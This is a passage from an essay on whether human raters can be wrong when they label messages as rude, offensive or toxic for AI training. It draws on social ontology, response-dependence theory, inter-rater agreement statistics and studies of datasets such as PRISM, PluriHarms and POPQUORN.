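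One of their examples is a well-known mushroom dataset based on a field guide that described some mushrooms as edible, some as poisonous and others as of unknown edibility. The dataset put the unknown ones in the poisonous class and kept no record of which they were. In another example, researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it reached 74% accuracy. When they merged the types into five, a new model reached 92%. Which set of labels is better depends on what mission planners need to know.

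A developer could change the vote on the noon message in the same way. Suppose that two of the seven raters who called it rude were unsure, because they didn't know how the sender and recipient usually wrote to each other. With a third option, "can't tell", the vote would have been five for rude, three against and two unsure. If the developer then counted the unsure answers as rude to be cautious, the record would again show seven to three.

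People construct the standard against which they score a model, whether the subject is mushrooms or manners. Högberg and colleagues' argument does not show that every fact is a human construction, since a harmless mushroom stays harmless when a dataset lists it as poisonous. It therefore gives no special support to the idea that raters make a message rude.

Their argument also matters more for the authority view because, if only a fair procedure makes a panel's decision right, people need to know what the procedure was. They can check a mushroom's label by testing the mushroom, even if the records are poor, but to check a purely procedural decision they need to know who chose the raters, what the question was and whose answers the developer removed. Högberg and colleagues recommend that developers document such choices and, where possible, build several ground truths for the same task and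 compare the results, though they grant that this takes work.

### Seven to three as a verdict

Under majority rule, the ten raters have decided that the noon message is rude. If the developer promised in advance to accept the result, it has a reason to use that label even if it disagrees. The three dissenters can still say that the panel misjudged what counts as polite in their field, just as players can say that the scorer missed a run.

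The promise alone doesn't give the panel much authority, because nobody chose the ten at random or made sure they represented the people affected. A random draw would fix that, but it would make the verdict depend partly on luck. Suppose that 60% of a community finds the message rude. A random panel of ten would have a majority for "rude" about 63% of the time, a majority against about 17% of the time, and a tie about 20% of the time. The verdicts against are mistakes if the panel's job is to report what most of the community thinks, but they may be as legitimate as the others if its job is to decide what the model should write. In that case, the developer also needs a fair rule for ties.

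The developer could instead treat the ten raters as assistants and overrule them. It might decide that the three who work in the recipient's field know best, and label the message "not rude". That label may well be more accurate, but it would be the developer's own judgment, and the developer couldn't fairly tell the public that a panel of raters had made the decision.

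## Whether the people who make a norm can be wrong about it

On the community view, people in the recipient's field make the norm that determines whether "Send me the report by noon" is rude. Any one of them can misjudge the message, but whether all of them could is less clear, because the norm may consist only of their own attitudes and habits. Philosophers have studied the same puzzle about money, marriage and other things that exist only because people treat them in certain ways.

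### The rule behind a banknote

The philosopher John Searle held that people create such things by collectively accepting rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". *Realism and Human Kinds* (Thomasson, 2003) gives the example of American banknotes. In the United States (C), a bill counts as money (Y) if the Bureau of Engraving and Printing issued it (X). A bill can buy lunch only because people accept this rule, not because of anything in its paper or ink. A norm of politeness can take the same form, for example that a bare command to a colleague (X) counts as rude (Y) in this office (C).

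Thomasson turns the formula into a dependence principle. For a kind K, such as money, it runs roughly as follows:

An item is K if and only if it meets some set of conditions that the group collectively accepts as sufficient for being K.

Suppose an office accepts that any bare command to a colleague is rude. By the principle, every bare command to a colleague is then rude there, because the office accepts the condition and the command meets it. The office could never discover that bare commands had been polite all along. By contrast, a whole population might accept that any heavy yellow metal is gold and be wrong, because atomic number determines whether something is gold, regardless of what anyone accepts.

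A group can't be completely ignorant of its own institutions. Gold existed before anyone knew what it was, but on Thomasson's account there is no money until people accept some conditions for being money.

### Mistakes that remain possible

Acceptance settles part (a) of the principle but not part (b). A forgery that everyone in a country took for a real bill still wouldn't be money, because the Bureau didn't issue it. Likewise, everyone in the office could be right about what counts as rude there but wrong to call the noon message a rude command, if they didn't know that the recipient had dictated it as a reminder.

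Thomasson's protection against error also covers only beliefs about what is enough to make something K. If the office believes that *only* a bare command can be rude, it may be wrong. People can be wrong about where their institutions come from, too. A society may think God chose its king when he is king because the society accepts him.

The protection from error belongs to the group as a whole, and one member can fail to know a rule that most of the others accept. Outsiders can be as wrong about another group's institutions as they can about gold. Epstein (2025), in *Social Ontology*, describes a 1992 case in which the High Court of Australia ruled that Indigenous people could hold title to land, and rejected the claim that they had lacked settled law or fixed connections to it. The Meriam people, who brought the case, had long followed customs about who lived where on Mer Island. If the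 court was right, people who denied that the islanders had such institutions were badly wrong about them, however well they knew British property law.

The seven raters from outside the recipient's field could make either mistake about the noon message, because they may not know what counts as rude in the field or what happened between the sender and the recipient. The three raters from inside the field are less likely to make the first mistake, but only to the extent that they share the field's understanding, and they are no less likely to make the second.

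Thomasson grants that people seldom have the accepted principles in mind. They may just treat some things as money and refuse others. A community that treats cowry shells as money can't be wrong about that wholesale, as it could be if it treated whales as fish. But if what people do determines the norm, they can misdescribe it. They might tell a developer that any message without "please" is rude, although none of them minds such a message from a close colleague. If the developer put that statement in the guidelines, raters would get a rule that the community doesn't follow.

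### Bigotry that nobody believes in

Something can depend on people's attitudes without depending on their attitudes about that thing. Thomasson points out that a group can be bigoted without anyone believing that it is. Its bigotry consists partly of beliefs about the abilities of people of different races, and its members need no beliefs about bigotry itself. Likewise, an economy can be in a recession before anyone has the concept of a recession. *Kinds Before Their Concepts* (2026) calls such kinds "opaque" and asks how historians can explain their emergence before people recognized them.

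The dependence principle doesn't rule out error here, because the group hasn't accepted any conditions for being bigoted. A panel could therefore agree unanimously that a message isn't bigoted and be wrong. This supports the earlier argument by Cercas Curry and colleagues that sexism doesn't depend on how any one reader feels.

Another of Thomasson's examples is the share of a population that supports the death penalty, a fact that depends on minds but can surprise everyone. The share of people who would call the noon message rude is the same type of fact. Everyone may know their own reaction and still misjudge the share, as in the office where most people privately didn't mind bare commands but thought their colleagues did.

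*Three Kinds of Social Kinds* (Khalidi, 2015) sorts social categories by whether people need to have thoughts about the category and whether they need to have thoughts about each instance of it.

| Examples | Must people have thoughts about the category? | Must someone recognize each instance? |
|---|---|---|
| Racism, recession | No | No |
| Money, war | Yes | No |
| Permanent resident, prime minister | Yes | Yes |

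A ten-dollar bill that falls from the printing press into a crack in the floor is money, although nobody has ever thought about it. Khalidi also imagines a border skirmish that grows and drags on without either country considering it a war. Historians might later correctly call it one, given the number of troops, the casualties and how long it lasted. Everyone involved in an event can therefore agree on what kind of event it is and be wrong.

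By contrast, a person is a permanent resident only if officials recognize them as one. Officials may wrongly believe an applicant has a criminal record, but their decision usually still settles whether the applicant is a permanent resident, much as the scorer's ruling in Hart's example settles the score.

Rudeness doesn't seem to need this kind of recognition. An insulting email is still insulting even if nobody opens it. People may not even need the idea of rudeness. Members of a community with no word for it might still avoid bare commands and feel slighted by them. If that is enough for bare commands to be rude there, rudeness is closer to racism and recession than to being prime minister, and Thomasson's argument protects the community from error less than it first appears to.

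### People who are wrong about money

The philosopher Francesco Guala argues that a group can be wrong even about money. In *Infallibilism and Human Kinds* (2010), he uses "infallibilism" to mean the claim that people can't be wrong about some features of institutions. He argues that this claim doesn't follow from the theory of collective attitudes that supposedly supports it, and that it fails to explain how money exists. In a passage that Khalidi quotes, Guala writes that what counts as money depends partly on "the causal properties of whatever entities perform money-like functions". For example, money has to work as a means of payment. If everyone sincerely accepted a new note as money but no shop would give anything for it, they would be wrong to think it was money.

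Something can also serve as a means of exchange whether or not people recognize it as money. *Money on My Mind* (Guala, Noyes and Keil, 2025) mentions prisons that ban cash, where cigarettes, stamps and packets of ramen have served this purpose. By contrast, people recognize one-cent euro coins as money but rarely pay with them.

In *Understanding Institutions without Collective Acceptance?* (2018), Mäkelä, Hakli and Amadae set out Guala's wider argument and defend Searle against it. Guala reasons that science can study only things whose nature doesn't depend on how people represent them. If money were whatever people accept as money, researchers could learn what it is by asking people what they believe, without testing anything. But social scientists study money, and their hypotheses can fail. Guala concludes that collective acceptance can't be what makes something money.

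Mäkelä and colleagues reply that any infallibility would belong to the members of the community, not to the scientists who study them. An economist from elsewhere could still be wrong about the community's money. They also distinguish a society's currency from money in general. Members may make something their currency by accepting it, without becoming experts on what money is. If the same distinction applies to politeness, the people in an office could settle whether bare commands are rude there and still be confused about what rudeness is.

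Guala's objection would be stronger if politeness had a function, such as letting people work together without feeling slighted. Suppose an office accepts "Per my last email" as courteous, but the phrase reliably makes readers feel insulted. Someone who defines politeness by its function would say the office is wrong about the phrase, while someone who defines it by acceptance would say the phrase is polite there and the office has an unpleasant norm.

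Ordinary judgments about money don't all favor one of these definitions. Guala and colleagues ran four studies. For the first, they recruited 200 people to read a story in which American society collapses, dollar bills fall out of use, and people trade with shells and cigarettes at different times. Across the studies, participants reliably called shells and cigarettes money only while those things served as currency. But many still called defunct currency money, apparently because somebody had made it to be money. Participants tended to either fully accept or fully reject defunct currency as money.

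The story gave participants the main facts, so ignorance probably does not explain that split. More likely, they differed in how they weighed a bill's original purpose against its current effect. Raters could disagree about an old-fashioned courtesy for the same reason, even if they all knew how readers take it.

### Setting up a category and belonging to it

Part of the puzzle comes from confusing two ways attitudes can matter. Epstein separates what sets up a social category, which he calls "anchoring", from what makes a particular item belong to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) compares this to the difference between what gives a word its meaning and what the word means.

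*Epstein on Anchors and Grounds* applies the distinction to a banknote named Billy. Billy is money because the Bureau of Engraving and Printing issued it. Collective acceptance of the rule explains why being issued by the Bureau makes a banknote money. On this account, nobody needs any attitude towards Billy in particular.

Epstein finds the same structure in Samuel von Pufendorf's 1672 theory of property. Pufendorf argued that property comes from tacit agreement, so the conditions for owning something can differ between societies. In some, a hunter who captures an animal on another person's land owns the animal, and in others the landowner does. A neighbor who says the hunter owns a particular deer is applying the local agreement, not making it, and can misapply it.

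When raters judge whether a message is rude, they usually apply a norm that already exists. Human attitudes may have created that norm, but it doesn't follow that a particular message is rude because ten raters think it is. Their ratings would help create a norm only if people came to treat them as a guide to how to write, for example because a widely used model had learned from them.

The separation isn't always clear, and Epstein acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether the factors that set up a category are also part of what defines it. People's reactions can also be among the conditions for belonging to a category. An office might accept that a message is rude if its recipient feels slighted. The recipient's reaction would then help make the message rude, but a rater could still be wrong about that reaction.

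### Borderline cases

*Are Social Kinds Vague and Does It Matter?* (2026) argues that collective attitudes don't fix the conditions for belonging to a social category. If they did, the group holding those attitudes would have infallible knowledge of what belongs to the category, and there would be no unclear cases, at least for the experts who set the conditions. But unclear cases are common. Even central banks disagree about what to count as money. The European Central Bank includes shares in money market funds, while the Bank of England leaves them out.

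Others draw nearly the opposite lesson. *Three sources of social indeterminacy* argues that if people's ideas help make social phenomena, and those ideas are disorganized, the phenomena will probably be messy too. In *Social Kinds, Social Objects, and Vague Boundaries*, Franda accepts that social things exist but denies that their categories have natural boundaries independent of human thought.

The 2026 argument requires more certainty than Thomasson's principle provides. If the office accepts that any message much blunter than usual is rude, its members can't be wrong that such messages are rude there. But "much blunter" has borderline cases, so they may have no way to tell whether the noon message qualifies.

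Whether a norm exists can also be vague. If 55 of the 100 people in an office object to bare commands, it may be unclear whether the office has a norm against them. A rater who answers "can't tell" might then be describing the situation accurately.

### When the best opinion decides

Response-dependent accounts offer another way to combine human judgment with the possibility of error. Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). Applied to rudeness, an account of this type has the form

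A message is rude if and only if suitable people, in suitable conditions, would judge it rude.

A tired rater who skims the message can be wrong, because that rater isn't in suitable conditions. Everyone who has judged the message so far could also be wrong, if they had all misunderstood who sent it. But suitable people in suitable conditions can't be wrong. Philosophers call their judgment the "best opinion".

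The formula needs careful handling because a version of it is true of almost anything. For example, a sum is correct if and only if people who never make mistakes in arithmetic would judge it correct, but those people are detecting a fact that doesn't depend on their judgment.

Crispin Wright, in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), connects the problem to the *Euthyphro*. Best opinion might follow the facts, as with sums, or it might fix them, as Euthyphro supposed the gods' love did for piety. For best opinion to fix the facts, Wright requires that:

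- people can know the formula to be true by thinking about the concept, without an investigation;
- the description of suitable people and conditions has real content, and doesn't just amount to "whatever it takes to get the answer right";
- whether someone meets that description doesn't depend on the facts in dispute;
- nothing else explains better why best opinion and the facts always agree.

Color is a fairly good candidate for something that people's judgments determine. A tomato is red if it looks red in daylight to people with statistically normal eyesight, and a doctor can test eyesight and a physicist can describe daylight without first deciding whether the tomato is red. Morality is a worse candidate. Wright argued in 1988 that a suitable judge of moral questions would need to be *morally* suitable, and whether someone is morally suitable is itself a moral question.

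Politeness falls somewhere in between. A developer could require raters who have worked in the recipient's field for at least a year, have read the whole exchange, know how senior each person is, are rested, and gain nothing from either answer. These requirements can all be stated without mentioning rudeness. But the developer would probably also want raters to understand what the sender meant, and someone who misses the insult in "with all due respect" hasn't understood the sender. Deciding which context raters need is hard for a similar reason, because the relevant context is whatever bears on whether the message is rude.

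The developer may also be tempted to change the requirements for raters after seeing their answers. If ten qualified raters split six to four, the developer could require two years' experience, then five, until all the remaining raters agreed. Unless the developer had an independent reason to think more experience matters, they would be using a prior opinion about the message to choose the raters who were supposed to judge it.

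Philip Pettit's *Realism and Response-Dependence* (1991) suggests how people might identify suitable conditions without listing them in advance. When two people disagree about a color, they look for something that interfered with one person's perception, such as poor light or color blindness, and discount that person's response. Suitable conditions are those free of anything that would lead people to discount a response in this way.

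A developer could try something similar by having the ten raters exchange reasons. If the seven learned that everyone in the recipient's field writes bare commands and then withdrew their answers, the developer would have good reason to discount those answers. If they learned this and still found the message rude, the two sides might be applying different standards. However, this procedure may never reveal an influence that affects everyone equally, because people start looking for interference when they disagree.

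The account must also specify when the suitable people live. Suppose that in fifty years nobody minds bare commands. If "suitable people" means people alive now, today's bare commands would still be rude. If it means whoever is alive when someone asks, those commands would become polite in retrospect. Most people would probably judge an old letter by the manners of its time, so the description of suitable raters should include a date as well as a field.

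### Toxicity as an effect on readers

Perspective API, a service that scores online comments, shows how hard Wright's requirements are to satisfy in practice. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind it, defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. The service scores each comment from 0 to 1. According to Jigsaw, a score of 0.8 means that about eight in ten people would perceive the comment as toxic. Jigsaw has announced that it will end the service after 2026.

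The part of the toxicity definition about leaving seems to set a response-dependent standard, because it describes a comment's effect on readers. Researchers could check it by recording who stops posting after a comment. If raters called a comment toxic but it drove nobody away, they would be wrong under this part of the definition.

But the definition of toxicity doesn't specify which people would leave or which discussion they would leave. A joke that keeps a gaming forum lively could drive people out of a support group for the bereaved. Judging comments only by whether they make people leave would also pick out the wrong ones. A Black newcomer's friendly greeting would count as toxic if it made the members of a racist forum leave, as would a courteous correction that drove away someone who hates being wrong.

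The words "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" rule out such cases, since a friendly greeting is none of these. But applying those words requires the same judgment that the effect on readers was supposed to replace. Jigsaw could instead limit the test to reasonable readers, but it would then have to identify them without asking whether they react properly to toxic comments. By Wright's standard, then, the definition doesn't show that readers' responses determine what is toxic.

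For a large public set of comments, Jigsaw asked raters whether each comment was likely to make *them* leave a discussion. Their answers were predictions about their own behavior, often in discussions they would never have joined. A score based on these answers can usefully estimate how people like those raters would perceive a comment, even though it doesn't record whether anyone left.

### Politeness, offensiveness and privacy

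The arguments suggest that people in a field can hardly be wrong about which ways of writing they treat as rude, at least as a group and over a long time. They can still be wrong about whether a particular message is rude, how to state their norm, and what their colleagues privately think. A developer therefore has good reason to learn the norm from people who live by it, and equally good reason to give them the context of each message and compare what they say with how they react to real messages.

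Asking whether something is offensive can mean asking one of three questions. The first is whether a remark offended a particular person, which is a fact about that person. The second is whether a word counts as an insult, which depends on a group's practice, but the people who use the word and the people it describes may belong to different groups. Speakers who all find a nickname harmless may be right about how they use it among themselves but wrong about what it means to the people it describes. The third is whether a remark is bigoted, and a whole society could agree on the answer and still be wrong.

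Privacy depends partly on rules that few people have read. *Institutional Externalism* argues against Searle that most people's beliefs about institutions are too rough to determine how those institutions work in detail. Hardly anyone could list the duties of a company's chief executive, or what they agreed to when they last updated their music software. The paper proposes instead that people share an intention to defer to laws, contracts and declarations produced by established procedures, and that the content of these documents determines the details.

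If that is right, raters could all agree that a clinic may pass on a test result and be wrong about what its contract with the patient allows. Reading the contract would correct the error, whereas asking more people with the same rough beliefs wouldn't. But a lawful disclosure can still break an expectation that patients and doctors share, and their practice is better evidence of that expectation than the contract is.

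### Which errors remain on each view

The four views of ratings disagree about what makes an answer wrong, so they also differ on which mistakes are possible. Six errors could affect the vote on the noon message:

- **Slip:** a rater means to choose "not rude" and clicks "rude".
- **Missing context:** a rater doesn't know that the recipient had asked for short messages.
- **Misapplied criterion:** a rater accepts that commands are fine between close colleagues, but forgets this when judging two close colleagues.
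- **Non-attitude:** a rater has no opinion about the message and picks an answer anyway, as survey researchers have often found people do.
- **Unrepresentative pool:** seven of the ten raters come from outside the recipient's field, so the result may misrepresent the field even if each of them answers carefully.
- **Mistaken shared criterion:** all ten raters treat a missing "please" as proof of rudeness, and it isn't.

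On the authority view, some of the answers depend on whether the panel is applying a standard, such as the field's norm, or setting one.

| Error | Measurement view | Perspectivist view | Community view | Authority view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the vote may still count |
| Missing context | Yes | Yes, if the context would change the rater's answer | Yes | Yes, if applying a standard; otherwise the vote is only ill-informed |
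| Misapplied criterion | Yes | Yes, if the criterion is the rater's own | Yes | Yes, if applying a standard |
| Non-attitude | Yes, as a guess that may be right by luck | Yes, because the rater has no view to record | Yes, unless the rater knows the norm despite having no personal opinion | The vote may count, but it expresses no decision |
| Unrepresentative pool | Only if it gives the raters a shared bias | Each answer stands, but the shares may misdescribe the population | Yes, unless the raters know the norm well | Yes, because it weakens the panel's right to decide |
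| Mistaken shared criterion | Yes, even if everyone alive shares it | No, unless the raters would reject it on reflection | Yes for the ten raters; no if the whole community lives by the criterion | Yes, if applying a standard; no, if setting one |

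## What disagreement among raters shows

Ten raters could split seven to three on the noon message for several reasons. All ten might be unsure and lean slightly towards "rude", or seven might be certain that the message is rude and three certain that it isn't. The three might come from a group with different manners, or the screen layout might have pushed some of the seven towards "rude". The four views of ratings treat these cases differently, but the vote is the same in each.

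### Measuring agreement with kappa

Developers usually start with kappa, which corrects raters' raw agreement for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 messages. They agree that 45 are rude and 45 are not. They disagree about the other ten, and each rater calls five of those rude. Their raw agreement is 90%. Since each rater calls half the messages rude, random answers in the same proportions would match 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

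Now suppose rude messages are rare. Both raters call one message rude and 89 not rude, and they disagree about the other ten as before. Raw agreement is still 90%. But each rater now calls only 6% of the messages rude, so chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.8872, and kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.11.

The low figure reflects a real problem. Of the 11 messages that at least one rater called rude, both raters called only one rude. Nearly all the messages they agreed on were ones that neither found rude.

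Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement, makes a much smaller correction for chance than kappa when one label dominates. It gives 0.80 for the first set of answers, as kappa does, but 0.89 for the second. Kappa is more useful for checking whether raters recognise the same rude messages, while AC1 is more useful for checking whether they would usually give a message the same label.

None of these statistics shows why raters disagree. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced raters reached an AC1 of 0.62 on whether texts contained stigma. In the next round, a newcomer joined two experienced raters and the AC1 fell to 0.22. The newcomer may have misunderstood the task, or the experienced raters may have developed shared habits. The sample was also small.

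### Four sources of disagreement

Raters can disagree because individuals are inconsistent, because they have stable differences of opinion, because they belong to groups with different standards, or because of how the developer presents the task. The four views make different predictions about each of these causes.

| Source | Measurement view | Perspectivist view | Community view | Authority view |
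|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rater's own inconsistency | Error, which repeated ratings should reduce | Error, unless the rater has changed their mind | Raters may waver while the norm stays the same | The vote is a weaker expression of a decision |
| Stable differences between individuals | Some raters are biased or less accurate | Normal, and worth keeping | Should shrink when raters report the norm instead of their own taste | Normal, and the voting rule resolves them |
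| Differences between groups | At least one group is biased or lacks knowledge | Normal, and worth keeping | Should follow the boundaries between communities | The make-up of the panel affects the verdict |
| Wording or layout | A fault in the measuring instrument | Different questions may draw out different valid answers | Should matter only if it changes which norm raters report | Whoever designs the task shares the panel's power |

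### Asking the same rater twice

A developer can tell whether raters are unsure or firmly divided by asking them the same question again. If each of the ten raters has a 70% chance of calling the noon message rude each time, a rater will give the same answer twice only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If seven raters firmly believe the message is rude and three firmly believe it isn't, nearly all of them will repeat their answers.

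*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends such checks for subjective tasks, as do Fleisig and colleagues. In 2023, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran studied how time and working in a second language affect repeat labels for hate speech.

In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether its comments were sexist. The researchers slipped 96 comments from earlier batches into later sessions, and raters repeated their earlier label 93.4% of the time (kappa 0.86). Different raters agreed much less, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53 and a split vote on 34.1% of the comments.

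Raters' inconsistency with themselves could explain less than a third of those splits. If the three raters were interchangeable, each would have the same chance p of calling a particular comment sexist. A rater who judged the comment twice would give different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), and the three raters would split with probability 3p(1 − p), which is one and a half times as high. The raters changed their answers 6.6% of the time, so interchangeable raters would have split on about 10% of the comments. The actual raters split on more than three times as many.

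Most of their disagreement therefore seems to reflect stable differences. Two raters were born in Morocco, lived there and held its nationality, yet one called 33.2% of comments sexist and the other 55.3%. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the raters averaged 98.3% on hidden test comments with clear answers. Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest that the raters had different thresholds for calling something sexist.

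But these nine raters had come through three pilot rounds and worked from detailed guidelines. Raters hired with less care may be less consistent.

### One greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues present much less reassuring evidence in their paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, and argue that many ratings are non-attitudes. The idea goes back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart gave nearly random answers on several issues.

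*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) draws on conversations between people around the world and 21 AI models. Participants scored each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the system recorded as a number from 1 to 100. One participant typed "Hello" on three occasions, got the same friendly greeting from the model each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

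To find such cases, Ghafouri and colleagues started with 136 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They kept the 44 pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were the same, then sorted them into four types.

| Type | Pairs | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The rater has no real preference | The greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 |
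| Constructed preference | 14 | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A noncommittal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | The rater misreads the item or misunderstands the task | An answer that only repeated the user's question, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | The rater has a real view that is still forming | An answer agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

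The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the inconsistent pairs, not of all ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers.

The sorting also relied on the researchers' judgment about, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the item. They classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, and they take this pattern as support for their categories. But the pattern follows partly from their assumption that nobody has stable preferences about small talk.

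PRISM's design suggests another explanation for the greeting's scores. Participants saw up to four answers to an opening message and scored them together on a slider that hid the numbers. The same greeting could have been the dullest answer in one set and the best in another. Kirk and colleagues also concede that the slider adds some noise to each person's scores.

A reward model usually learns from comparisons between answers. If a rater is more generous with every answer on one day than on another, the order of the answers stays the same. So the three scores for the greeting don't show that the participant would have ranked it inconsistently against the same alternatives.

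Ghafouri and colleagues also found that wording affected ratings in a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They chose three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

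A 100-point swing is hard to defend, but raters on average also scored the first reactor prompt 15 points higher, so many of them may have seen a difference that the researchers did not. "Maximize power output" sounds more like an engineering goal than "ignoring alarms" does.

### The labels that changed for 18.6% of prompts

The finding with the greatest practical consequences is that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgment of harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. Its meaning depends on how Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared each rater's scores for different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy:

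inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected in random groups of that rater's scores

Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is. A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across randomly selected prompts. The researchers read this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

Disagreement among raters can also be a sign of careful judgment. Suppose one rater scores five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, while another gives all five 70. The first rater's scores vary more, perhaps because that rater noticed that asking where a chief executive went to college is less harmful than asking for a child's personal details. The second rater may have given identical scores because they didn't read the prompts closely.

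The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt. They counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above the midpoint. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half reversed the majority label on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11.

Some reversals are likely whenever a developer removes half the raters, because close votes can change. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many of the 17 reversals were due to selecting for consistency. The more consistent half also rated content 13.2 points more harmful on average, so keeping only those raters makes the standard stricter, but not necessarily more accurate.

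The result is good evidence that labels from five raters depend heavily on which raters a developer keeps, but weaker evidence that the removed ratings reflected no real judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing such ratings would improve a reward model.

### Is consistency the right test?

Consistency alone does not show that a rating is a sound judgment. A rater who always clicks the first button is perfectly consistent. Repeat ratings also do not reveal a misunderstanding that affects all of a rater's answers, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge.

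A rater who answers inconsistently may still have a real preference. Suppose a rater slightly prefers one answer and picks it 75% of the time. If asked the same question twice, they would give different answers 37.5% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a weak preference can be reasonable, but they object to treating it the same way as an answer with no preference behind it.

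A scale with many points can also make ratings inconsistent. A rater may not know whether a routine greeting deserves 50 or 100 but still call it polite every time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking only whether such content is acceptable. On the community view, a rater with no personal opinion may still know the norm, so the developer should test whether the rater describes the norm consistently.

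Repeat questions are still worth asking because they are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 rating project. The results are most informative if the developer also asks raters why they changed their answers.

### Agreement about politeness and offensiveness

Much of the evidence about politeness comes from two datasets whose creators handled disagreement very differently. The older one, the Stanford Politeness Corpus, comes from *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013). It contains more than 10,000 requests from Wikipedia editors and users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Five people in the United States rated each request on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite".

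The researchers adjusted each rater's scores to a common scale before averaging them, because raters might use the slider differently. This removes differences in how strict raters are overall, which is sensible calibration on the measurement view. But someone may sincerely find most requests impolite, so on the perspectivist view the adjustment may erase a real difference of opinion.

They then sorted the requests by average score and checked how often all five raters put a request on the same side of the scale.

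| Requests | Least polite quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Most polite quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 62% | 8% | 3% | 51% |
| Stack Exchange | 37% | 4% | 6% | 46% |

Some of this pattern is inevitable, because a request that divides raters will usually get a middling average. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues concluded that the middle scores were less reliable, so they trained and tested their politeness classifier only on the top and bottom quarters. The classifier correctly classified 83.8% of the Wikipedia requests, close to the 86.7% that a new set of human ratings achieved. But both figures leave out half of the rated requests, including most of those that people disagreed about. *Studying Politeness across Cultures Using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (2020) later used the corpus in the same way.

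The corpus therefore shows that people share a standard for clearly polite and clearly impolite requests. It offers little help with a message that divides raters seven to three, because such a message would probably have fallen into the discarded half. The researchers also told raters to imagine that a co-worker had emailed them each request. On the community view, the ratings are evidence of American office manners, which Wikipedia editors may not share.

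The newer dataset, POPQUORN, kept the disputed items. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, recruited raters who matched the US population in sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were on a scale from 1 to 5. In another, 506 people rated the politeness of 3,718 emails. Some came from the energy company Enron, and the rest were versions that other participants had rewritten to be more polite.

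Pei and Jurgens measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that uses the same scale but works when different people rate different items. Alpha was 0.29 for offensiveness and 0.43 for politeness.

These figures describe individual ratings, and averages can be much more reliable. A standard formula estimates how reliable the average of k ratings is:

reliability = k × alpha / (1 + (k − 1) × alpha)

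Each comment had 8.7 ratings on average, which gives a reliability of about 0.78 for offensiveness. Another panel recruited in the same way should therefore rank the comments similarly, even though individual raters often disagree.

Raters gave the rewritten emails an average politeness rating of 3.6, compared with 2.8 for the originals, so as a group they could recognize an attempt to be polite.

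### Differences between groups

Pei and Jurgens also estimated how raters from different groups would score the same item. The table shows some of the differences, in points on the five-point scale.

| Comparison | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters compared with White raters | +0.29 | +0.13 |
| Black raters compared with Hispanic raters | +0.59 | +0.14 |
| Ages 60–64 compared with 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
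| Graduate degree compared with high school | +0.05 (not significant) | −0.14 |
| Women compared with men | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.04 |

Black raters found comments more offensive than White raters did, but they also found emails more polite, so they were not stricter about everything. The group differences in politeness ratings were all much smaller than the 0.8 points that rewriting an email added.

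These average differences probably explain only a small part of the disagreement. Two raters who disagree on this scale are at least one point apart, and most of the averages differ by much less. But two groups could have the same average score and still disagree strongly about particular comments, because larger differences in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

Pei and Jurgens compared their results with the original offensiveness scores for the same comments. White raters' averages correlated at 0.66 with those scores, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. Pei and Jurgens suggest that the original raters were probably mostly White.

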